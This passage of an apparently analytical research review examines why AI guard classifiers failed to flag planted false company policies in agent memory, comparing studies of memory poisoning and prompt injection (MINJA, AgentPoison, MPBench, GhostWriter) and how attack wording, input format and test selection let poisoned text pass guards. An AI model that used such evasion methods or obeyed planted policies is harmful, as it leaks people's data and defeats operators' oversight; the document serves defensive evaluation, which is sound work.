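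OpenAI reports that classifiers that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary don't usually catch fully developed attacks, but it gives no detection rates. Its example is an email that worked against ChatGPT in half of the tests with one particular user request. The email looked like routine correspondence about staffing, but it contained a command telling the assistant to send an employee's details elsewhere. OpenAI compares the classifier's task to detecting a lie, "often without necessary context".

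## The view that the guards lacked the right training, input or policy

On this view, the two guards scored zero because of how they were built and how the researchers called them. A guard would catch many of the same documents if its developer trained it better and its operator gave it the right text and the company's rules. AprielGuard is the best case to examine because Ahad and colleagues present it as the specialist in memory poisoning.

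### What AprielGuard learned about memory

*AprielGuard* (Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues, 2025) describes a general safeguard model with eight billion parameters. The model gives a safety verdict, which covers toxic content, privacy violations, fraud and similar harms, and an adversarial verdict, which covers attempts to manipulate an AI system.

The training data is entirely synthetic and contains about 328,000 examples, of which 93,000 are adversarial. A planted policy would belong to the rarest combination, safe but adversarial, which has about 21,000 examples, or 6% of the total.

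The paper doesn't give the number of examples that involve memory. Its appendix contains a taxonomy of safety risks and another of manipulation techniques, such as encoded text, role play and claims of authority. Neither has an entry for memory. A third list covers attacks on agents. Its heading for memory poisoning has one entry, whose name suggests confusing the agent about a tool. The next heading, for hijacking an agent's context, has 24 entries, including one called "memory_pollution" and two whose names suggest overriding or rewriting a policy.

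The paper doesn't explain any of these entries, and it introduces the list as the labelling scheme for a test set, not for the training data. The training data includes agent workflows, so it may well include some attacks on memory, but nothing in the paper supports the description "trained specifically on memory poisoning".

The way the team built the data also makes a miss on a false policy less surprising. The appendix lists 11 kinds of text, including questions, tweets, emails and announcements, but no company policies or business records. To avoid repetition, the team also discarded any new example whose embedding had a similarity score above 0.7 with one already in the set. A genuine policy and a false version with one changed clause would usually score higher than that, so the filter would tend to remove the pairs that could best teach a classifier the difference.

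The team also had a language model write explanations for the labels, and told it to treat a manipulative request as non-adversarial if the thing requested is harmless. That instruction conflicts with the paper's example of a safe but adversarial text, which asks only for a greeting. A request to put customer numbers in a report also looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the company's rule.

Better training might not have caught the 70 documents. But AprielGuard's score of zero is weak evidence that training on memory poisoning fails, because nobody outside ServiceNow knows how much of that training the model received.

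### Which part of the input AprielGuard judges

AprielGuard's prompt has a slot for the text under inspection, followed by instructions that define the risks. What the guard judges depends on the kind of text:

| Text submitted | Safety verdict covers | Adversarial verdict covers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ending with the assistant's reply | That reply | The last user message |
| Conversation ending with a user message | That message | That message |
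| Standalone text, such as a document or a whole agent workflow | Everything | Everything |

Suppose a user asks an agent for the board report, a search returns the planted policy, and the agent replies with the report. If a company submits this finished exchange to AprielGuard as a conversation, AprielGuard checks the report for safety and checks the user's innocent request for attacks. Neither verdict covers the policy, which comes between the request and the report. Both verdicts would cover the policy if the company submitted the same exchange as a standalone workflow.

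Ahad and colleagues don't report which mode they used or how they laid out the input. Putting a document in the wrong slot could explain why AprielGuard flagged nothing at retrieval. It could also explain the adversarial verdicts on the finished reports, which may have been verdicts on the users' requests.

This explanation is weaker for ingestion, where the guard received each document by itself. AprielGuard would check such a document for attacks whether the researchers submitted it as standalone text or as a user message, and would skip it only if they labelled it as an assistant's reply. AprielGuard also flagged one of the five bare commands at ingestion, so at least one of its verdicts covered the text.

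The instructions may also matter. They list 18 typical attack scenarios, nearly all about what a user might type, and none mentions stored documents.

### The same guards on agent workflows

Kasundra and colleagues also built a benchmark of 4,326 simulated agent workflows. They placed attacks in prompts, reasoning traces, tool parameters, messages between agents, and memory. The table compares the results with those on public collections of attack prompts and conversations:

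| Guard | Public sets: detection rate | Public sets: false positive rate | Workflows: detection rate | Workflows: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard-8B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 81% | 16% | 82% | 90% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 81% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37% | 4% | 18% | 8% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 77% | 17% | 75% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 44% | 1% | 19% | 1% |

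AprielGuard did far better than the others on the workflows, though its detection rate fell from 91% to 84% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The team that trained AprielGuard also designed the test. The results aren't broken down by type of attack, so the 91% can't be read as a detection rate for memory poisoning.

The Granite Guardian results are more useful for understanding the score of zero. Version 3.2-5B flagged 82% of the attacks but also 90% of the harmless workflows, so its flags didn't distinguish the two. On the public sets, it flagged only 16% of harmless items. In Ahad and colleagues' study, it flagged older memory attacks and one bare command, but none of the 70 planted policies. It is therefore probably reacting largely to the form of its input. The newer 3.3-8B version flagged less on workflows than on the public sets, and its detection rate fell from 81% to 21%.

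Granite Guardian also checks for only one category of risk at a time, which the operator has to choose. Ahad and colleagues don't report whether they set it to check for harm or for jailbreaks, and its result on the same policy might differ between the two.

In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, the AI company Mozilla.ai tested prompt-injection detectors on attacks hidden in emails and in tables, and found a similar dependence on format. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but 2% of those in tables, while PIGuard caught 96% and 94%. Testing only Sentinel, and only on tables, would have made these attacks look almost undetectable. The attacks were inserted instructions, however, so PIGuard's success doesn't show that it would catch a false policy.

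### Text that is cut, split or never screened

Guards also differ in how much text they can read at once. Llama Prompt Guard 2 accepts 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about a page. If an operator sends it a longer document and the software cuts off everything past the limit, the verdict covers only the beginning.

Kasundra and colleagues avoided this by splitting long inputs into overlapping pieces and using the highest score. But every extra piece is another chance of a false alarm. If a guard flags a harmless piece with probability $f$, and the pieces are independent, it flags a harmless document of $n$ pieces with probability

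$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

When $f$ is 1%, a harmless text split into 20 pieces already has an 18% chance of being flagged. This may partly explain why Prompt Guard 2 flagged 71% of the harmless workflows, some of which ran to 32,000 tokens. Splitting also hides any problem that shows only when two distant passages are compared, such as a policy on page 2 that contradicts one on page 30.

A short context window probably doesn't explain AprielGuard's zero. Its training included texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and in a separate test on 282 long inputs it detected 98% of attacks with an 11% false positive rate.

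In deployed systems, some text may never reach a guard. Hermes, for example, reads its memory from the system prompt, so a guard that checks only user messages and tool results never receives the memory entries.

*LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, describes a defence with two layers, one that runs before the model reads its prompt and one that checks tool calls. The first layer is needed because by the time the agent makes a tool call, the injected text may already have influenced its plan. This layer checks the incoming prompt or the conversation history, so the operator would have to make sure that this input includes the stored memory. Even then, the layer searches for patterns typical of suspicious instructions, and a false policy written in ordinary business prose doesn't contain them.

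Ahad and colleagues placed guards at retrieval, so an unscreened route doesn't explain their result. But if a deployed system has such a route, its guard could miss even attacks that it would recognise.

### Judging the whole trajectory

Many guards judge only the last message of an exchange. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes guards that receive the whole trajectory, the record of what an agent did and what its tools returned. These guards label it unsafe if the agent behaved unsafely at any step, even if the final answer looks harmless.

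The researchers tested them on 250 safe and 250 unsafe synthetic trajectories with an average of about nine turns. Converted into counts, the results for three models were:

| Model | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 17 (6.8%) | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model | 132 (52.8%) | about 74 (30%) |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B, the same model after training | 239 (95.6%) | about 25 (10%) |

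According to the paper, existing guards score low because they often miss unsafe intermediate steps and because their developers trained them mainly on prompts and short chats.

The last two rows use the same underlying model, so comparing them isolates the effect of training. Without special training, the model caught about half of the unsafe trajectories and raised many false alarms. With training, it caught more and raised fewer false alarms. AgentDoG probably benefited from being tested on data generated by the same process as its training data, though with different tools. But its detection rate also rose on two benchmarks from other groups, from 62% to 98% on R-Judge and from 33% to 77% on ASSE-Safety.

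None of this tests memory poisoning. AgentDoG's list of risk sources includes injected instructions and misinformation in documents, but not the agent's own memory. Its guards also classify trajectories by the agent's behaviour, so a trajectory in which the agent resists an attack counts as safe.

In the customer-number example, the trajectory would include the search, the false policy and the report that followed. That is more than the output guards in Ahad and colleagues' study received. As with the agent's reasoning, the guard would still need the company's real rule.

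### Guards that accept a written policy

Some guards can take such a rule as part of their input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, judges text against a policy that the operator writes and can change without retraining the model.

*SafePro* (2026) is a benchmark of unsafe requests to agents that do professional work. The 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard, given a policy based on the benchmark's own criteria, detected 50.5% of these requests. Qwen3Guard, which uses fixed categories, detected 10.9%. The two models also differ in size and in how they reason, so the policy may not account for the whole gap.

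A general policy may not be enough. Kasundra and colleagues used AprielGuard's taxonomy as the policy for the same guard, and the guard caught only 19% of the attacks on agent workflows.

Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, tested specific rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on using certain identifiers. Before an agent acted, a guard received the user's request, the proposed action, the policy and the visible state of the system. Every violation involved a tool the agent was allowed to use, so the guard couldn't succeed just by recognising forbidden tools.

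The guard was Qwen3-14B, a general model. In the main test, its results before and after ten rounds of training were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions flagged | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| Permitted actions flagged | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Attack episodes in which a forbidden action went through | 19.6% | 8.2% |
| Harmless episodes with a blocked action | 3.6% | 7.5% |

When its input included the policy, the model flagged nearly all the forbidden actions even before training. Training mainly made it use its highest warning level more often, and only that level stopped an action.

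This is good evidence that a missing rule can be the main obstacle. However, the attacks came through user requests, not memory. The guard could also detect each violation from a single action, which is easier than finding a false policy in a document store.

Ahad and colleagues' study contains a similar comparison, although they don't present it as one. They used Microsoft's Phi-4, a general model, as the judge to check the agents' outputs. Phi-4 needed to be told which identifier was forbidden. With that information, it found violations in most cases, while AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged none of the finished reports.

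The comparison is limited because the study also uses Phi-4's verdicts to define violations, so Phi-4's error rate there is unknown. In Shang and colleagues' test, Phi-4 flagged 91% of forbidden actions but also 18% of permitted ones, a rate of false alarms that would heavily burden most companies.

### What a written rule leaves unsolved

Real policies contain many rules, some of which depend on others. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first had only independent rules, the second added exceptions and conditions, and the third expressed such rules in invented terms. The guard had to name exactly the rules that the conversation violated, which is harder than just flagging a violation.

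The 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard gave the following shares of fully correct answers:

| Policy | Whole policy at once | One rule at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions added | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented terms | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Checking one rule at a time recovered most of the loss from exceptions, because the researchers had already gathered the context relevant to each rule. But it requires a separate check for every rule, and the policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules.

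Exceptions are especially relevant here because a planted policy can read like an exception to an existing ban. When a policy had exceptions, a common error among the models was to apply one because a single phrase seemed to match, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it didn't apply.

Smaller judges may not apply even short written criteria reliably. Mozilla.ai gave FlowJudge three worked examples and three criteria for a correct software call. FlowJudge caught 52% of the faulty calls. Agreement between repeated runs was 0.26 to 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

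Developers are training newer guards for this task. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports strong results at detecting violations of user-defined policies in agents' behaviour. It also states that broader deployment studies are needed to establish how reliably such guards support intervention.

For the customer-number policy, giving the guard the company's ban would help most at the output stage, where the guard could compare the finished report with the ban. At ingestion, the guard still couldn't distinguish the planted document from a genuine change to the policy.

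The operator would also need to keep the guard's rules where people who upload documents can't change them, and update them whenever the company's policy changes. In Shang and colleagues' test, the attacker could not alter the policy the guard received. But in Ahad and colleagues' system, the attacker adds a false policy to the store where agents look up the rules. If the guard took its policy from that store, it could receive the false rule and approve the report.

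## The view that the test design produced the zero

The test design may also have contributed to the zero, through the documents the researchers included, the controls they chose or the things they did not measure. Nobody appears to have published a critique of the study, so the objections to it rest on its own tables and appendices. Ahad and colleagues answer some of these objections in the paper, and others are easy to answer fairly.

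### How 117 candidates became 70 documents

Ahad and colleagues set four requirements for their documents, including that each one get past every guard at every checkpoint. Later they write that the documents pass all classifiers "by construction". Taken literally, this would make the zero meaningless, because any guard, however good, scores zero on the documents left after researchers throw out the ones it flags.

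The paper's figures allow a partial check:

| Type of document | Machine-drafted candidates | Researcher-written candidates | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, names the identifier and cites a regulation | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Financial, wording close to the agents' searches | 54 | 6 | 30 |
| Financial, never names the identifier | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Health, names the identifier and cites a regulation | 13 | 4 | 11 |
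| Health, wording close to the agents' searches | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Health, never names the identifier | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 87 | 30 | 70 |

The paper calls the final step "proportional selection" but doesn't describe it. The numbers tested are not proportional to the numbers of candidates, since the researchers kept 14 of 16 in the first row and 30 of 60 in the second.

The paper reports no guard verdicts from this stage. WildGuard's verdicts probably did not decide the selection, because it flagged ten of the 70 documents at ingestion and they stayed in the set. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged none of the 70, so the results do not provide the same evidence for them. At the extreme, if AprielGuard had flagged all 47 rejected candidates, its detection rate over the full 117 would be 40%. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but a description of the selection step would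 have ruled it out.

Human judgement did affect which texts were kept. The annotators judged whether a text contained language that seemed harmful, manipulative or adversarial in intent, which is close to what a guard judges. Keeping only the low-concern texts would therefore tend to remove those a guard could catch. This assumes that the paper prints the concern scale backwards. If the printed scale were right, the researchers kept the more suspicious texts, and the zero would be more surprising. The annotators rated all 70 documents according to the appendix on these ratings, but only the machine-drafted ones according to the main text.

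The researchers' own candidates did not go through these ratings, and at least 12 of them must be among the 70. Six are the financial documents that never name the identifier. At least six more are in the first row, where the researchers tested 14 documents but had only eight machine-drafted candidates. AprielGuard passed all of these too, so the human screening can't explain the whole zero. The paper describes the researchers' candidates as "design-verified" but doesn't explain whether this included running the guards.

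Ahad and colleagues could reply that a real attacker would also choose text that looks harmless. An attacker could go further than they did by testing drafts on the guards, since all four are public downloads. This is a good defence of the documents as a model of a careful attacker, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. A test on selected documents can show that an attacker is able to find text that passes these guards, but it doesn't establish that false policies in general carry no signal.

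### Ten older attacks as positive controls

A positive control is an attack that researchers expect a guard to catch, included to show that the test setup works. Ahad and colleagues used ten, five modelled on the MINJA attack and five on AgentPoison. All four guards flagged all ten.

Chance can't explain AprielGuard's split between ten of ten and none of 70, which would have a probability of less than one in a trillion if the type of text made no difference. But the paper doesn't report at which checkpoint the controls ran, so their results don't rule out a fault in the input at retrieval or output.

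*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user who can only send queries gets the agent to store records in which its own reasoning substitutes one patient, drug or product for another. The paper states that MINJA bypasses Llama Guard on both the input and the output side because the text reads as plausible reasoning, but it gives no detection rates. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeats that such moderation has proven ineffective against MINJA, but it relies on the earlier paper for this claim and notes that few studies have measured it.

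Dong and colleagues, who created MINJA, report that Llama Guard misses it, while Ahad and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 caught all five imitations. Different guard versions may partly explain this, since Dong and colleagues cite the original Llama Guard from 2023. The texts may also differ. During a MINJA attack, the early queries contain an added note that openly steers the agent, and the last ones are ordinary questions. An imitation of an early query would be much easier to catch than an imitation of the final stored record. Ahad and colleagues don't say which one they imitated, and the ten texts are not yet public.

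AgentPoison is probably an easy control too. According to Dong and colleagues, the attacker writes records directly into the memory, and the attack depends on an optimised trigger in the text. The trigger could give a classifier the kind of odd pattern that Dash and colleagues would call a strong signal.

Ahad and colleagues' main point is the contrast that the guards catch familiar kinds of attack but miss the new one. That reading is reasonable if the imitations are faithful. But a faithful imitation of MINJA should have evaded Llama Guard 3 at least some of the time, unless Meta's guard improved a great deal between versions. If the imitations were cruder than the originals, the controls show only that the guards can detect crude attacks. The older attacks also differ from the false policies in several ways, including form, wording and the kind of harm they cause, so the contrast can't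 show which difference mattered.

### Five blunt commands and an exact test

The researchers rewrote five documents as plain commands, which comes closer to isolating one difference. WildGuard flagged four of the five, and AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged one each. The paper reports running all four guards on these texts but gives no result for Llama Guard 3.

From this, Ahad and colleagues conclude that policy wording gets the documents past the guards. Fisher's exact test can check this by taking the total number of flags as fixed and computing how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For AprielGuard's single flag, that chance is about 7%, whether the comparison is with all 70 policy documents or with the 65 that the paper uses. The 65 are an awkward comparison group because the paper includes only documents that passed AprielGuard and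 Granite Guardian at every checkpoint, which guarantees zero flags among them.

WildGuard's four flags among the commands and ten among the 70 policy documents at ingestion make 14 flags among 75 texts. The chance of four or five of those flags falling on the commands is

$$p = \frac{\binom{14}{4}\binom{61}{1} + \binom{14}{5}}{\binom{75}{5}} \approx 0.004.$$

That is fairly strong evidence that wording matters for WildGuard, but the data barely support the same claim for AprielGuard, the guard that the paper's argument mainly relies on.

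Both calculations treat the commands as a separate random sample, but the researchers wrote them from documents already in the set. Comparing each command with its own policy version would be cleaner, but the paper doesn't report those pairs for WildGuard. Five pairs would be too few anyway, because even if a guard changed its verdict on all five in the same direction, a two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.06.

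The detection rate rose for all three guards with reported results, from 14% to 80% for WildGuard and from zero to 20% for the other two. This supports the study, and a larger set of commands might well confirm the effect. But AprielGuard missed four of the five commands even when no policy wording disguised them. It may not classify a request to include an identifier as an attack, which fits the view that the guards lacked the company's rule.

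### How high the true detection rate could be

A guard that flags nothing in a test may still catch a small share of such documents in general. If it flags each document independently with probability $p$, the chance of no flags among $n$ documents is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any higher detection rate would produce a zero less than one time in twenty. The bound depends heavily on what counts as a separate test:

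| Counted as a separate test | $n$ | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every check in both runs | 508 | 0.6% |
| Every check in the main run | 340 | 0.9% |
| Every document | 70 | 4.2% |

The paper emphasises the 508 checks, but the formula requires independent tests. If a researcher gave one document 508 times to a guard that always returns the same verdict for the same text, the formula would still give 0.6%, although the researcher would have learned about only one document. The real checks were more varied, but those that start from the same planted document are likely to have related results, so 4.2% is the fairer figure.

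The 168 extra checks from the multi-session run add especially little evidence. The researchers drew the run's 14 documents from those the paper counts as valid, so AprielGuard had already passed every one of them.

Even 4.2% may be too low a bound for false policies in general, because the 70 documents are not fully independent of each other either. One language model drafted many of them, and they all concern the same four identifiers. For the researcher-written documents that skipped the human ratings, the bound is about 22% if there are only 12.

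None of this makes the guards useful in practice. A guard with a detection rate of 4.2% would catch one such document in 24, and few companies would pay for that. The bound also accounts only for chance. If the researchers submitted the text in the wrong format, running more checks would have repeated the mistake.

### The missing scores and false positive rates

The paper states that the result "is not a threshold issue" and that the guards would miss the documents however they were tuned. Its reason is that the documents share no surface features with the attacks the guards were trained to detect. This is an interpretation that the guards' scores could have tested, but the paper reports only counts of verdicts.

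Suppose AprielGuard gave the planted documents scores around 0.3 and genuine policies scores around 0.05. A threshold of 0.2 would then catch nearly all the attacks with few false alarms. If both groups scored around 0.01, no threshold would be useful, but the paper's table would show zero in either case.

Ahad and colleagues could answer that most operators use a guard with its default settings, so the number of flags reflects the protection they would get. That is correct but incomplete. It is also disputed whether raw scores mean much when a guard outputs text labels. But all four guards have public weights, so the researchers could have recorded the probability of each label and let readers judge how much the scores mean.

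They could also have measured a false positive rate by running the same check on the 90 genuine background documents already in the store. If AprielGuard had flagged none of them, the upper bound on its false positive rate would have been 3.3%. The paper's comparison of defences has a dash for AprielGuard's false alarms.

A guard that catches no attacks has failed whatever its false positive rate, so the missing rate doesn't weaken the basic finding, but it does limit the explanation. If AprielGuard also passes every genuine policy, it may classify all policy text as safe regardless of the details. If it flags some genuine policies but none of the planted ones, it is responding to some difference between the two groups, which casts doubt on the claim that they are indistinguishable.

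A detection rate alone can be misleading. In the same study, Ahad and colleagues tested A-MemGuard, a defence designed for agent memory. It caught seven of 14 planted documents but also blocked eight of ten legitimate ones.

### Two measures of harm

How much it matters that the guards flagged nothing depends on how much harm the documents did. The paper found harm in 19.5% of outputs with the name search and in 87.7% with Phi-4 as judge. These percentages match 38 and 171 of 195 outputs, one from each of three agents for each of the 65 documents that had an effect.

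Ahad and colleagues attribute the gap to the documents that never name the identifier and those worded to resemble the agents' searches. They say these documents lead to reports that convey the identifier without naming it. For example, a report could list customer numbers under a heading that the search doesn't recognise.

This can't be the full explanation. Those two groups make up 41 of the 65 documents, so they account for at most 123 outputs. The judge added 133 violations, so at least ten must come from documents that name the identifier openly.

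Subtracting the clean-store rate partly protects against a judge that flags everything as a violation. The mean gap of 0.692 equals 135 of 195 outputs, which leaves 36 violations, or 18%, when the store was clean, so Phi-4 did not flag every report. But subtraction removes only errors that are equally common with and without the planted document. If an agent repeats the false policy's language without listing any numbers, and Phi-4 counts that as a violation, the error appears only in the poisoned runs and inflates the gap. The paper reports no human check of Phi-4's verdicts that would show how often this happened.

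The paper calls the name search conservative, but the search can count false violations as well as miss real ones. For example, it would count a report stating that it leaves out customer numbers as a violation.

The size of the effect may also depend on what else is in the memory. Sunil and colleagues tested MINJA on a health-records agent with one pair of patients. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. After they added six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%. Ahad and colleagues' store held 90 documents, but it is unclear how many of them stated the ban that the planted policies contradicted.

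The choice of harm measure also affects what the output guards could have detected. The agents in the test system look up and summarise policies, and it is unclear whether they had any real customer numbers to disclose. If a report includes a statement that customer numbers belong in it, but no actual numbers, it exposes nobody's data and "safe" may be the correct verdict. The output checks would then be weak evidence that the guards missed an attack. The ingestion checks don't have this problem, because the guards received the planted document itself.

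## Whether the text still carries a detectable signal

Ahad and colleagues' verdicts don't show whether planted policies differ from genuine ones in a way a classifier could use. Other researchers have tested detectors on planted texts, and some also measured false positives. The explanations of the zero predict different results in such tests. If the text carries no signal, a detector can raise its detection rate only by raising its false positive rate by the same amount. If the guards lacked training, training them on the right examples should raise the detection rate much more than the false positive rate.

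### How MPBench measures an attack

The most informative test comes from Dash and colleagues. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. Each attack case combines a routine task, such as reading an email or a file, with a planted text. The language model Llama-3.1-70B generated the cases from templates. Some harmless cases contain information the agent should save, and the others contain nothing worth saving.

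The attacks fall into six classes. Three have a strong signal: plain commands to store something, commands that take effect once the user gives a routine reply, and claims repeated across a document. The other three have a weak signal: false facts, invented records of past tasks, and task logs that lead the agent to save a harmful step as part of a procedure. Each class has 600 cases except the last, which has 240 and applies only to Hermes.

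When an attack reached memory, the researchers started a second session with a related question, and a language model judged whether the agent's response reflected the planted entry. The rates for later sessions therefore cover only attacks that reached memory.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: reached memory | OpenClaw: influenced later session | Hermes: reached memory | Hermes: influenced later session |
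|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | Strong | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command | Strong | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Repeated claim | Strong | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| False fact | Weak | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False task record | Weak | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Harmful procedure | Weak | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

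Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that changed a later session. On Hermes, this was 37% to 71% for the strong-signal classes and 26% to 36% for the weak-signal ones. On OpenClaw, it was 5% to 9% and 0.5% to 4%, respectively. The weak-signal attacks worked less often on both agents, but on Hermes they still succeeded at least a quarter of the time.

### Four defences on strong and weak signals

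Dash and colleagues then tested four defences against prompt injection. PIGuard is a small classifier, and DataFilter is a language model trained for this task. CommandSans is designed to remove instructions from text, and PromptArmor asks a large general model to look for an attack.

| Defence | Parameters | All attacks flagged | Strong-signal | Weak-signal | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
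| PIGuard | 86 million | 38.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 8 billion | 23.0% | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 279 million | 52.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 70 billion | 67.7% | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

Every defence caught far fewer weak-signal attacks than strong-signal ones. DataFilter and CommandSans both flagged harmless items more often than weak-signal attacks, and DataFilter did so more than twice as often.

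The paper doesn't report the number of cases in this test, but the sample was probably much smaller than the full benchmark. Nearly all the rates match whole numbers out of 300 attacks (180 strong and 120 weak) and 300 harmless items. For example, PIGuard's 18.3% would be 22 of 120. DataFilter's rates for strong and weak attacks don't fit this pattern. The researchers may have taken 60 cases from each of five classes and left out the harmful procedures, which would explain the split, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

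PromptArmor's result counts against the claim that weak-signal texts are indistinguishable from harmless ones. It flagged 42.5% of the weak-signal texts and 1.0% of the harmless ones, a difference of 41.5 percentage points. For any text-only detector, that difference can't exceed $d$, which measures how much the attack texts as a group differ from the harmless ones, so $d$ must be around 0.4 or higher in this dataset. With 120 attack texts and 300 harmless ones, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the difference would still be about 0.33.

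This estimate applies to MPBench's texts, and the benchmark's harmless cases aren't matched to the attacks by topic, form or length. Many of the attacks have goals such as stealing passwords or skipping identity checks. A detector could do fairly well by flagging any text about logins, but it would also wrongly flag genuine security notices. PromptArmor also ran on Llama-3.1-70B, the model that wrote the attacks, which may have affected its results.

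### What retraining changed

The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning. The last column gives the percentage of weak-signal attacks flagged minus the percentage of harmless items flagged.

| Defence | Strong-signal flagged | Weak-signal flagged | Harmless flagged | Weak minus harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% → 48.3% | 18.3% → 46.7% | 0.3% → 5.3% | 18.0 → 41.3 |
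| CommandSans | 68.3% → 72.8% | 28.3% → 43.3% | 45.0% → 8.7% | −16.7 → 34.7 |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% → 74.4% | 42.5% → 42.3% | 1.0% → 2.7% | 41.5 → 39.7 |

Dash and colleagues conclude that detection did not meaningfully improve. They point to PromptArmor, where even a strong model gained nothing from adaptation, and infer that the weakness is structural and not due to the model or its training data. The overall rates partly support this reading, since PIGuard rose only from 38.3% to 47.7%.

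The overall rate, however, doesn't show how much PIGuard improved on the weak-signal attacks. After retraining, it caught more than two and a half times as many of them. If the counts above are right, it went from 22 to 56 of 120, which is far more than chance would explain. Retraining must have changed which texts PIGuard scored as suspicious, rather than just making it flag more of everything, as a lower threshold would. A lower threshold could explain the rise in false positives, but it can't reduce the number of strong-signal attacks caught, and that number fell slightly (by about six of 180, which could be chance). If the weak-signal texts had carried no signal, PIGuard's detection rate on them could not have risen 28 points while its false positive rate rose only five.

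CommandSans is an even clearer counterexample, because it caught more weak-signal attacks while its false positives fell from 45.0% to 8.7%.

PromptArmor is weaker evidence for a structural limit than the paper suggests. It works by prompting a general model, so adapting it may have meant little more than rewriting the prompt, and the paper doesn't describe the changes. The adapted version's detection rate was also ten points lower on the strong-signal attacks, which do carry a visible pattern. That looks more like an unsuccessful adaptation than a limit on what can be detected from the text.

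Three very different defences all caught between 42% and 47% of the weak-signal attacks, which does fit the structural view. Perhaps only a little under half of these texts contain something detectable. It would help to know whether the defences caught the same texts, and whether those were false facts or false task records, but the paper doesn't split the results by class. If there were 60 of each, PIGuard's 56 detections could all be false task records. It would then have caught none of the false facts, which are the closer match for Ahad and colleagues' policies.

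PIGuard may also have learned to recognize the benchmark's cases instead of the attack. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers separated training cases from test cases, and cases from the same templates would resemble each other even if no case appeared in both sets. *Passing the Test You Trained On*, an October 2026 re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, recommends checking for this kind of overlap, including training data generated the same way as the test data.

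The retrained PIGuard would have limited practical use. In a store with 10,000 harmless documents and ten weak-signal attacks, it would catch about five attacks and raise about 530 false alarms. The original PromptArmor would catch about four attacks and raise 100 false alarms.

### Polite texts and commanding ones

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of wording. Their attack, GhostWriter, sends an email or calendar invitation containing false information for the recipient's assistant to save. They wrote two versions of each of 16 scenarios, one that gave commands and one that described false facts or made a polite request.

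DataFilter caught none of the texts in either version. PromptArmor, this time running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of the commanding texts but only 6% of the polite ones. The researchers noticed that the model tended to treat authoritative language as the sign of an injection. The scenarios were the same in both versions, so most of the drop probably comes from the wording. The test is small, though, and Torres and colleagues give no false positive rate for either detector.

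The 6% is also much lower than PromptArmor's 42.5% on MPBench's weak-signal attacks. Both the underlying model and the texts differed, so it's hard to say which caused the gap. A detection rate for "weak-signal attacks" doesn't carry over from one benchmark to another.

Torres and colleagues' own filter, AM-Sentry, did much better on the polite texts. It asks a language model to assess each candidate memory before the agent stores it, and it comes in three levels of strictness:

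- The first level asks only whether the information will be useful later. With GPT-5.4-mini it let through about 97% of the polite attacks.
- The second also scores where the information came from and how reliable it is. With GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash it still let through at least 70%.
- The third uses a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, and rejects a memory outright if the risk is too high. It let through 15% on average with three of the four models, but 77% with Llama-3.1-8B.

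The filter's third and strictest level considers the source and any contradiction with existing memories as well as the text, so it isn't a text-only detector. But the second level also considered the source and achieved much less. Some of the improvement may therefore come from judging the text by what would happen if the agent believed it. That would support the view that guards fail partly because of the policy they apply. However, the third level changed several things at once, and the paper doesn't report which checklist items caused the rejections.

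The paper also gives no false positive rate for AM-Sentry, but it measures how well the agents could still recall facts and use tools in a simulated working week, and reports little loss for most models. The attackers in these tests did not know about the filter, so an attacker who did might get more through.

### A scanner for inserted instructions

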